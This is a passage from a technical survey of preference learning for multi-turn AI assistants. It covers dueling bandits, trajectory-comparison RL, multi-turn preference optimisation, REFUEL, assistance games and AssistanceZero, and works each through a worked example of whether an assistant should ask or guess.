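Guessing beats asking in 60 per cent of comparisons, even if raters never make a mistake. It also beats the financial-year guess 60 per cent of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner among the three options. But its expected return is 0.31 lower than that of asking. The win rate doesn't depend on $q$, so if no user ever noticed an error, guessing would still win 60 per cent of the time but return only 0.2.

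Less accurate raters can actually give a better result. Suppose they follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the returns as scores. They then often confuse 1 with 0.85 but rarely confuse −1 with 0.85, and guessing wins only

$$0.6\,\sigma(0.15) + 0.2\,\sigma(-0.15) + 0.2\,\sigma(-1.85) \approx 0.44$$

so asking is now the winner. If the raters become ten times as sensitive to differences, guessing wins 53 per cent and takes the lead again. The errors carry information about size, because people make fewer of them when the difference is large. Perfectly accurate comparisons contain no such information.

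Ranking asking and guessing by expected return doesn't require knowing the exact value of an unnoticed error. With the other values unchanged, asking is better whenever that error is worth less than 0.55, so guessing is better only if passing on false figures is nearly as harmless as correcting them on the spot. One could still defend the win rate because comparisons are used precisely when nobody can measure returns exactly, and because a majority of users would have been happier with the guess. But a developer who cares about rare, serious errors needs some measure of their size as well as a count of wins.

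Other methods deal with parts of this problem. Preference-based reinforcement learning compares trajectories and accounts for how actions change the state, and Nash methods look for von Neumann winners over whole conversations.

### Choosing comparisons economically

Dueling bandits are most useful for deciding which comparisons to run. In Yue and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons needed to tell two options apart grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is how far the better option's win rate exceeds one half. This factor is about 11 for an option that wins 80 per cent of the time, 25 for one that wins 70 per cent, and 10,000 for one that wins 51 per cent. A developer who compares every pair the same number of times wastes most of the effort on options that are clearly bad. Their algorithm avoids this by comparing a current favourite with all the remaining options in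 turn and dropping any option as soon as it is clearly worse.

The right measure of efficiency depends on who makes the comparisons. Liu and colleagues distinguish live users from paid annotators. Live users suffer from every bad response, so the learner has to keep regret low throughout. With annotators, only the final model matters, so the learner can show poor responses if the resulting comparisons are informative. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, a method based on Thompson sampling reached higher win rates than the methods it was compared with. On a summarisation task, it also needed fewer comparisons to reach a given win rate than drawing pairs from the current model or using two other active methods.

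*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a gap in quality that doesn't shrink. Its method, Neural-ADB, picks the prompt for which some pair of responses differs most from the comparisons already collected. The first response it selects for that prompt is the one with the highest estimated reward. One version of the method chooses the second by adding an uncertainty bonus to each response's estimated reward, and another uses Thompson sampling.

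Verma and colleagues measure success by the largest gap, over all prompts, between the rewards of the best response and the one the policy chooses. If preferences between responses follow the Bradley-Terry model and some technical conditions hold, their bound on this gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/T}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ measures how complex the problem is. For a fixed $d$, collecting four times as many comparisons roughly halves the bound. Their experiments used synthetic preference data, so they don't show how much human labelling the method would save for a large language model.

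Chen, Lv and Xie selected more than 100 papers that combine bandits with language models for their survey. The uses include choosing prompts, deciding when to call a tool and adapting to individual users. Bandits suit such decisions when the result is visible immediately and has little effect on what comes next. The methods for choosing which comparisons to make could be even more useful for whole interactions, because a rater comparing two 20-turn conversations must read 40 turns to give one answer.

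## Preference-based reinforcement learning over whole interactions

In preference-based reinforcement learning, raters compare trajectories, and the learner uses these comparisons to train a policy for a multi-step problem. Much as in RLHF, the developer usually fits a reward to the comparisons, then looks for the policy with the highest expected return under that reward.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with large neural networks. Raters watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games, and picked the better one. The researchers assumed that raters respond to the total reward in each clip:

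$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a sum of rewards in place of a single score. If the rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in the first clip and 0.3, 0.1 and 0 in the second, the totals are 0.8 and 0.4, and the rater should pick the first clip 60 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards for individual steps until the totals fit the recorded choices, so nobody has to score each step. The researchers also allowed a 10 per cent chance of a random answer, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

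With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Raters had to keep working while the agent learned. When the comparisons came only from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

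Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame, and a finished conversation is a very long clip. The people in these experiments only judged clips and never acted alongside the agent, so the fitted reward did not depend on human actions.

### What a fitted return recovers

Suppose raters compare finished interactions from the guess-or-ask example. They follow the Bradley-Terry model with the returns as scores, and $q = 0.5$. Asking then wins about 55.8 per cent of comparisons with guessing the calendar year. A 95 per cent confidence interval around that win rate excludes one half when

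$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.558 \cdot 0.442}{n}} < 0.058$$

which takes about 280 comparisons. Even then, the observed win rate has an even chance of falling short of 55.8 per cent, so a developer who wants an 80 per cent chance of a clear result needs about 580. If users notice every error, guessing is better by 0.03 but wins only 50.7 per cent of the time, and the same calculation gives about 17,000 comparisons.

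A developer who fits a return instead uses the same answers to give each outcome a score. The Bradley-Terry model converts each win rate into a difference between two outcomes' scores.

| What happens after a guess | Probability | Win rate against asking | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guess is right | 0.6 | 53.7% | +0.15 |
| It is wrong and the user notices | 0.2 | 46.3% | −0.15 |
| It is wrong and the user does not notice | 0.2 | 13.6% | −1.85 |

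Weighting the differences by their probabilities gives −0.31, which equals the gap in expected return. If the developer already knows how often each outcome occurs, roughly 200 comparisons are enough to show that asking is better. The scores can also be reused when users change. If users come to notice 80 per cent of errors, the developer can reweight the same three numbers and get −0.106. The overall win rate would need new comparisons, because it combines how often an outcome occurs with how much people mind it.

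The two methods can even disagree about which action is better. If raters are ten times as sensitive to differences, guessing wins 53 per cent of its comparisons with asking. A right guess beats asking 82 per cent of the time, a noticed error loses to it 82 per cent of the time, and an unnoticed error practically always loses. Asking has the higher fitted return as long as unnoticed errors win less than 4.7 per cent of their comparisons with it, and the developer can be 95 per cent confident of this if an unnoticed error loses 62 comparisons in a row. The fitted return therefore favours asking even though guessing wins more comparisons, provided that the logistic formula still holds for very one-sided comparisons.

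Fitting a reward function to preferences can fail if raters never make mistakes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins a prize. These raters prefer winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The risk is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, and collecting more of these comparisons can't show whether it is.

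Comparing short clips with the same number of steps can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because the constant raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The constant can still change the best policy. In a maze where each step has a reward of −1, adding 2 makes every step worth +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the exit. Knox and colleagues found that this ambiguity badly damaged learning in tasks that can end early. For an assistant, the constant can determine whether the reward favours solving a problem in two turns or dragging it out to ten. Comparing finished conversations of different lengths helps, because a constant per turn changes their totals by different amounts.

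### Judging results or judging decisions

Summed reward may also misdescribe how raters choose between clips. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit with one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because only the second contains any damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best possible ones:

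$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau^2) - \text{regret}(\tau^1)\big)$$

$Q^*$ is the Q-value when the agent acts optimally afterwards, and $V^*$ is the highest $Q^*$ of any action in a given situation. In the guess-or-ask example with $q = 0.5$, asking has a regret of 0 and guessing has a regret of $0.85 - 0.54 = 0.31$, whether or not the guess is correct. A rater who judges regret prefers asking to a lucky guess 58 per cent of the time, whereas one who judges returns prefers the lucky guess 54 per cent of the time.

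Regret has a theoretical advantage. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, it identifies a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if raters make no mistakes. In the risky prize example, such raters would choose the risky action when the prize is 11 and the safe one when it is 9, so their choices show which action is better. But regret assumes much more about the raters, who have to recognise good decisions when they see them. In the sales example, they would need to know how often users overlook errors.

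The researchers tested the two models on online workers, who compared routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better and led to better policies. But the vehicle always moved as directed, so the experiment does not show whether people overlook bad luck or discount good luck.

The two models agree if both trajectories start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. Conversations do involve chance, because the user's reply is unpredictable, so a developer can fit the wrong model without noticing. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. If raters judge regret at $q = 0.5$ and the developer treats their answers as judgements of returns, every outcome of a guess gets a score 0.31 below asking. Those scores give the right policy for these users. If users began to notice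 every error, the same scores would still rank asking higher, although guessing would then be better.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence them. A developer who wants scores for outcomes should therefore ask raters explicitly about outcomes. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to fit and much research already relies on it.

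### Comparing two finished conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) applies trajectory comparisons to dialogue. Shani and colleagues argue that rating single turns can be harmful because the value of a reply depends on what happens later. For example, a seller may name a very high price as part of a strategy that leads to a better sale, even though the price looks like a mistake on its own.

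A clarifying question poses the same problem. In the sales example, asking is worth 0.85 if the assistant uses the user's answer and 0.39 if it doesn't. If it uses the answer with probability $u$, asking is worth $0.39 + 0.46u$, which is more than the 0.54 that guessing is worth when $u$ is above about one third. A rater who sees only the question can't know $u$, but one who reads the finished conversation doesn't need to, because they can see whether the report contains the right figures.

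Shani and colleagues model a conversation as a contextual Markov decision process:

1. The process draws a context $c$, such as the opening request.
2. At turn $h$, the assistant sees the conversation so far, $x_h$, and writes a reply, $y_h$.
3. The other party responds at random according to $p(x_{h+1} \mid c, x_h, y_h)$, which produces the next state.
4. After $H$ turns, the conversation ends in state $x_{H+1}$, which contains the whole transcript.

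For each comparison, the assistant has two conversations starting from the same context, and a rater picks the better one. The aim is to find the von Neumann winner among policies for whole conversations, which is the policy that solves $\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$. If both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so both playing it is a Nash equilibrium.

To train individual replies, the method needs a value for each of them. The preference-based Q-value is the probability that a conversation will beat one from a rival policy $\pi'$ if the assistant gives reply $y_h$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

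$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi') \mid x_h, y_h\big]$$

The full version subtracts a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for drifting from a reference model $\mu$ in the rest of the conversation.

The rival always starts from the beginning of the conversation, not from $x_h$. Suppose that $q = 0.5$, the rival guesses the calendar year, and raters again follow the Bradley-Terry model with the returns as scores. Asking has a Q-value of 0.558 at the start. If the assistant has instead guessed wrong and the user has passed on the false figures, its chance of winning is about 0.20, and nothing it does afterwards can raise it. If the rival started from the same position, the chance would be 0.5 and would no longer reflect the earlier mistake.

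Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), the main algorithm in the paper, uses the current policy $\pi_t$ as its own rival, and updates every reply by

$$\ln \pi_{t+1} = \eta_t\, Q + \alpha\eta_t \ln \mu + (1 - \alpha\eta_t) \ln \pi_t + \text{constant}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, every term refers to the same reply at the same point in the conversation, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The first term on the right makes replies that lead to winning conversations more likely, and the next two keep the new policy close to the reference model and to the previous policy. Shani and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learning rate,

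$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\alpha \,\|\, \pi_t) \le \frac{32\,H\,B^2}{\alpha^2 (t+1)}$$

Here $\pi^*_\alpha$ is the equilibrium with the drift penalty included, $B$ is the largest possible size of a Q-value, and the divergence covers whole conversations. The latest policy therefore approaches the equilibrium in proportion to $1/t$, and the developer doesn't have to average over earlier policies. The theorem assumes exact Q-values and a separate update for every possible conversation. The limit given for $B$ also depends on the smallest probability that the reference model assigns to any reply. That probability is tiny for a language model, so the bound can't be used to estimate how long training takes.

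MTPO optimises the probability of winning, so it has the same weakness as win rates. With the very sensitive raters described above and no drift penalty, its equilibrium is to guess. Shani and colleagues also give a multi-turn version of RLHF, which fits a Bradley-Terry score to each finished conversation and maximises the expected score. With enough data from the same raters, this method would learn to ask.

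### Education Dialogue and Car Dealer

Shani and colleagues tested these methods with language models in every role. In Education Dialogue, a teacher explains a topic to a student who may prefer discussions, lectures or hands-on activities, and the teacher doesn't know which at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, and the researchers trained smaller T5 models on them to play teacher and student. Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences the teachers learned from.

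Both single-turn baselines compared two replies at the same point in a conversation. In one, the judge estimated how each reply would affect the rest of the conversation. In the other, the student and teacher continued both conversations to the end before the judge chose. The table shows how often a slightly modified version of MTPO won across 1,000 conversations per comparison, with Gemini Ultra as the judge.

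| Opponent | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations only | 91% | 96% |
| Single-turn RLHF with estimated effects | 72% | over 93% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

The results were closer with a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL. The modified MTPO won 63 per cent of comparisons with the single-turn RLHF baseline that continued both conversations, and multi-turn RLHF won 59 per cent. Shani and colleagues suggest that this baseline lost because its value estimates went out of date as the policy changed, a problem that IterPO addresses by re-estimating Q-values. The baseline also compared only replies from the same point, not whole paths.

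These wins don't show that students learned more, because learning was not measured. The judge's instructions defined a good interaction by elements "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clear, enthusiastic explanations and encouragement to ask questions. The teachers therefore learned to produce conversations that a model rated as good teaching. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to multi-turn RLHF in general.

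In Car Dealer, one model sells a car to another, and the reward is the sale price. Ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to the price averaged 58.4, while MTPO averaged 57.1 when it learned only which of two sales was better. When MTPO and multi-turn RLHF both learned from a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO averaged 58.6 and RLHF 53.2, even though the comparisons came from a Bradley-Terry model, as RLHF assumes. Shani and colleagues think that a model of preferences may generalise better than a model of rewards. Comparing whole conversations doesn't by itself make an assistant helpful to the other party, since this dealer learned to make its customer pay more.

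### Regressing on the relative future

MTPO trains a second network to estimate how promising a conversation is at each point, which takes extra memory and can make training unstable. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid this with a method called REFUEL. It repeats these steps:

1. The current model talks to a user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two replies, $y$ and $y'$, at that turn and continues each conversation to the end.
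3. A reward model scores the two finished conversations, $\tau$ and $\tau'$.
4. Training adjusts the new policy $\pi'$ so that its change from the old policy $\pi$ matches the difference in scores:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi'(y \mid s)}{\pi(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi'(y' \mid s)}{\pi(y' \mid s)}\right] \approx r(\tau) - r(\tau')$$

The difference between two final scores is noisy, but on average it equals the difference between the Q-values of the two replies. In the sales example with $q = 0.5$, asking has the higher Q-value by 0.31. If $\eta = 1$ and the model starts equally likely to ask or guess, each round multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.31}$, about 1.36. The probability of asking rises to 58 per cent after one round and 96 per cent after ten.

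Gao and colleagues call it trivial to return to an earlier point in a conversation, because a developer can give a language model the same partial conversation twice. This works for the assistant and for a simulated user, but a real user who has read one reply can't respond to the other as if she had never seen the first.

Their guarantee compares the trained model with any policy whose behaviour the training data cover. After $T$ rounds, the shortfall in expected return is at most proportional to

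$$H\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s C_y\, \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average squared error in step 4. $C_s$ and $C_y$ measure how much more often the comparison policy reaches a situation, or gives a reply, than the model does in training. If a good policy always asks and the model asks only 1 per cent of the time, $C_y$ is 100 and the second term is ten times as large as with full coverage. A model that has almost stopped asking learns little about asking, as with IterPO.

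In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B learned from conversations of up to five turns with Llama-3.1-70B, which simulated the user. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the 8B model before this training. Variants of REBEL, the single-turn algorithm that REFUEL builds on, help separate the effects of two changes. The table gives average win rates over the five turns.

| | Train the last turn only | Train any turn on the final score |
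|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns come from a dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Earlier turns come from the current model | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change adds two to three points, and the gain from both together is almost exactly the sum of the two. Both changes also helped the other two single-turn algorithms in the study. These results support the concern from behaviour cloning that a model should be trained in the situations its own replies create, and they show a separate benefit from scoring replies by their later consequences.

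Gao and colleagues also report that their 8B model outperformed the 70B model in long conversations. Its win rate at the fifth turn was 58.6 per cent, compared with 55.4 for the 70B model, but it was behind over the first three turns and on average (56.6 against 61.2). Each win rate comes from 500 conversations and has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the 8B model's lead at the fifth turn could be chance.

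### How many comparisons a policy needs

Finding a good policy among many takes more comparisons than choosing between asking and guessing. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, extend the regret analysis of dueling bandits to trajectories. In each round, the learner runs two policies and a rater compares the results. The score of a trajectory is

$$s(\tau) = \langle \phi(\tau), w \rangle$$

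The learner is given the $d$ features $\phi(\tau)$ but not their weights $w$. For the sales report, the features could record whether the figures were right, whether the assistant interrupted the user and whether a false figure was sent out. Features can depend on the whole trajectory in any way, so the score need not be a sum over steps, and the best policy may depend on history. The analysis also assumes that the features and weights are bounded and that raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

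Regret here is the gap between the best policy's expected score and the average score of the two policies shown, added up over $T$ rounds. If the learner knows how the environment responds, regret grows at most in proportion to $SHd\sqrt{T}$, where $S$ is the number of states, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore halves with four times as many comparisons. The bound for an unknown environment, which applies when the environment includes a person whose reactions the developer can't predict, also grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

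The number of states makes these bounds impractical for conversations, in which every transcript is a separate state. With only ten possible messages at each point, there are 100,000 possible transcripts after five messages. The algorithm is also computationally infeasible, according to Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*.

Pacchiano and colleagues also show that regret in scores and regret in preferences are equivalent up to a constant factor when the features and weights are small. The result relies on defining the preference between two policies as $\sigma$ of the difference in their expected scores. By this definition, asking is preferred to guessing 57.7 per cent of the time, close to the 55.8 per cent of comparisons it wins. If raters are ten times as sensitive, which is outside the range the equivalence result covers,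 the definition gives 96 per cent, but asking wins only 47 per cent of comparisons. In that case, learning to maximise expected score is a different task from learning to win comparisons.

Agnihotri and colleagues measure only the quality of the final policy. Their algorithm, PSPL, starts from $N$ existing comparisons and collects new ones over $K$ rounds. In each round, it draws two plausible versions of the rewards and the environment, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks the rater to compare the results. This extends double Thompson sampling from single options to policies. The shortfall of the final policy is at most roughly proportional to $\sqrt{S^2 A H^3 / K}$, where $A$ is the number of actions.

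PSPL also accounts for the rater's quality. One parameter describes how consistently the rater picks the trajectory they score higher, and another describes how well they know the true reward. In simulations on two standard control problems, existing comparisons helped more when the rater was more competent. PSPL outperformed earlier methods on these problems and in a test on image generation.

Agnihotri and colleagues say their bound falls to zero exponentially fast as $N$ grows and the rater becomes an expert. This is hard to reconcile with the risky-prize example, in which perfectly accurate comparisons never reveal the better action. Their argument estimates the best action in each situation by counting how often each action appears in winning and losing trajectories. With perfectly accurate raters in the sales example, guessing wins 60 of every 100 comparisons with asking, so this method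 selects guessing however many comparisons the developer collects.

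## Assistance games: a shared reward that only the human knows

In an assistance game, the person whose preferences count is one of the players, unlike the raters in preference-based reinforcement learning, who judge interactions from outside. She and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only she knows what it depends on. The assistant has to infer what she wants from her actions.

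The standard definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, both players see the state $s_t$ and choose an action, and the environment moves to the next state. Both then receive the reward $R(s_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \omega)$, where the hidden parameters $\omega$ describe what the human wants. (Most papers write $\theta$, which already stands for the AI's weights in the trajectory formula.) The players' shared return is

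$$J(\pi_H, \pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \omega)\right]$$

| Part of the game | In the guess-or-ask example |
|---|---|
| State, visible to both | The request, the report so far, earlier messages |
| Human actions | Answering a question, correcting a figure |
| Assistant actions | Guessing, asking |
| Hidden reward parameters $\omega$ | Calendar year or financial year |
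| Starting probabilities, known to both | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Shared reward $R$ | The returns listed for each outcome |

The trajectory objective leaves $r^*$ unspecified, and an assistance game defines it as whatever this particular user wants. Averaging $R$ over users with the same history, as before, gives a joint reward of the kind Chen and colleagues propose.

### The human as environment or as player

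*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents an earlier version of the idea, in which the person is part of the environment. In its hidden-goal model, a person pursues one of several goals, such as reaching a particular folder on a computer, and takes turns with an assistant that can't see the goal. The person follows a fixed policy, which need not be good.

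Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead look for the best pair of policies, and the human's policy can include teaching. In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\omega$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \omega$, with every $\omega$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

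Suppose $\omega = 0.49$. If the person ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In general, the total is $92(1 - \omega)$ if she makes two staples and 51 if she makes one of each, so making one of each is better than making two staples when $\omega$ exceeds $41/92$ (about 0.446). By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips when $\omega$ is below $51/92$ (about 0.554). An expert demonstration, which behaviour cloning treats as ideal data, is therefore not always the best way to show an assistant what one wants.

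The best pair of policies may also depend on a convention that nobody has agreed on. In the sales example, users could type "FY" whenever they mean the financial year. The assistant would then never need to ask, and the pair would earn 1 every time, assuming no penalty for typing two extra letters. If the assistant relies on this convention but the users don't know about it, the assistant fills in the calendar year for all of them and the pair earns 0.54 at $q = 0.5$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program both players to follow an agreed plan. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study players who learn over repeated rounds. The paper measures the gap between the pair's total reward and what the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

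### Reduction to a single-agent problem

If the human policy is fixed, the game becomes a problem for one agent. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020). The construction treats $(s, \omega)$ as the state of a larger environment and the human's action as part of that environment's response. After the assistant acts, the probability that the human does $a^{H}$ and the state becomes $s'$ is

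$$\pi_H(a^{H} \mid s, \omega)\; P(s' \mid s, a^{H}, a^{AI})$$

Both factors are given, so only the assistant's policy is left to choose. Since the assistant sees $s$ but not $\omega$, this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The assistant keeps a belief $b(\omega)$, which is a probability for each value of $\omega$, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

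$$b_{\text{new}}(\omega) \propto b(\omega)\, \pi_H(a^{H} \mid s, \omega)$$

Suppose the user opens a table of monthly totals from January to December before typing her request. If 80 per cent of people who mean the calendar year do this and only 10 per cent of the others do, the probability that she means the calendar year rises from 0.6 to $0.48/0.52$, about 0.92. Her action has then told the assistant enough that guessing is worth 0.91 at $q = 0.5$, more than the 0.85 for asking.

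Fern and colleagues prove that the reduced problem is still PSPACE-complete, so no efficient algorithm for it is known, even if the environment involves no chance. They found an easier special case in which each helpful action earns a bonus of 1, an unhelpful one does no harm, and the person is competent alone. In that case, an assistant that always takes the action most likely to help right now falls short of one that knows the goal by, on average, at most the entropy of the goal distribution. For 1,000 equally likely folders, the entropy is about 10 bits, so the assistant misses at most about 10 bonuses on average. In two game-like tests with people and a test on finding folders, assistants based on such shortcuts substantially reduced the user's effort.

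The version with two free policies also reduces to a POMDP. An imaginary coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives the human an instruction for every possible goal $\omega$. With 5 human actions and 10 possible goals, the coordinator must consider $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, sets of human instructions at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also works for humans who don't act optimally.

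### The price and value of a question

RLHF learns a reward first and optimises it afterwards. Data from past users may show that 60 per cent mean the calendar year, but not what the current user means. In an assistance game, the assistant keeps learning about $\omega$ while it works, and its actions affect how much it learns.

The 0.31 by which asking beats guessing at $q = 0.5$ is the value of the answer minus the price of the question. Knowing the year raises the return by 0.46, and the interruption costs 0.15. If $p$ is the current probability of the calendar year and is at least one half, asking is better than guessing the calendar year when

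$$(1 - p)(2 - 1.7q) > 0.15$$

The left side is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the average loss from a wrong guess. A question becomes less valuable as the assistant learns more about the user or as the user becomes more careful. At $q = 0.5$, the assistant should stop asking once $p$ exceeds about 0.87, and it needs no separate rule about clarifying questions.

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) shows what goes wrong when an assistant doesn't weigh the penalty for asking a question against the value of the answer. The assistant chooses among slot machines without knowing their outcomes or a person's preferences about those outcomes. Each question to the person carries a penalty of 1, and the assistant never sees the rewards from the machines. If it learns first and then only acts, there is always some chance that it has settled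 on the wrong machine and will keep losing reward, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Expected regret grows in the same way if the assistant keeps asking at regular intervals forever.

Thompson sampling does no better, because the assistant never asks a question. Asking earns −1 and a machine never earns less than 0, so asking never looks like the best action. Information-directed sampling weighs the expected loss from an action against the information it provides, and its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Jeon and Van Roy also criticise the 2016 game for assuming that both players fully understand the environment.

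Preference learning over finished conversations can also produce an assistant that asks, as the fitted returns showed. The more important difference is that preference learning gets its score from a rater, who may overlook false figures and prefer the conversation that contains them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on $\omega$, so an unnoticed error earns the assistant 2 less than a right answer, even if everyone is satisfied. This protection requires $\omega$ to be known during training, as it is in a simulation, where the simulator sets it.

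### AssistanceZero: planning with an unknown goal

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. The Minecraft task of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Its world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid in which each position contains air or one of nine kinds of block. The task has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. The goals are houses that people built for an earlier dataset. An assistant can help dig a foundation with little knowledge of the planned house, but it needs to know a lot about the plan to add decorations.

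The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), built almost nothing with the shared reward. It had to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions from the same noisy reward. Even the best variant, which added rewards for the assistant's own blocks and extra training on block placement, built only 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules of the game. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a plan the assistant can't see, so the network has to estimate both. It takes in the history and has four outputs, called heads:

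| Head | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which assistant actions are promising | The actions that search preferred |
| Value | The return from this point on | The return that followed |
| Reward parameters | Which block belongs in each position | The true house plan |
| Human action | What the human will do next | What the human did |

To choose an action, the assistant repeats a simulation many times:

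1. Starting from the current situation, it picks an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations or that the policy head recommends and the search has rarely tried.
2. It samples a human action from the human-action head and works out the resulting state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses, weighted by the probabilities from the reward head.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not yet explored, estimates the rest of the return with the value head, and updates its estimates for the actions along the way.

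AssistanceZero is most likely to choose the actions that its search tried most often. With a behaviour clone as the human, it built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the human's place-and-break actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training and used only the policy head, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play. In a separate test, a version without memory contributed nothing, which is unsurprising because the assistant has to infer the plan from the history.

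### Choosing among eight human models

The reduction needs a human policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were trained with reinforcement learning, one using PPO and one using AlphaZero, to build a known house alone. Three were behaviour clones, trained on 18 recorded games by five people. One clone learned from people building alone, one from people with a human helper, and one from both. The other three used piKL, which starts from a clone's predictions and uses tree search to find actions that are both human-like and productive. The table compares the two reinforcement learning policies with the clone and piKL policies based on all the recordings. The prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a policy gives higher probabilities to what people did.

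| Human model, building alone | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reinforcement learning models built far too fast and predicted people badly. The clone predicted individual actions best but fell behind over a whole game, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. The piKL model predicted almost as well and worked at about a human pace. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight, the piKL models generally produced the best assistants, and the two reinforcement learning models produced the worst.

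### Results with simulated and real people

For the main comparison, the researchers trained AssistanceZero with the piKL model in the table. One baseline predicted the human's next action and carried it out when the prediction was high-confidence, much as a code-completion tool does. A second baseline was trained further to imitate an expert human helper. The first two columns of results come from simulations on new houses, and the ratings are from a study with 16 people.

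| Assistant | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 240 | 2% | – |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

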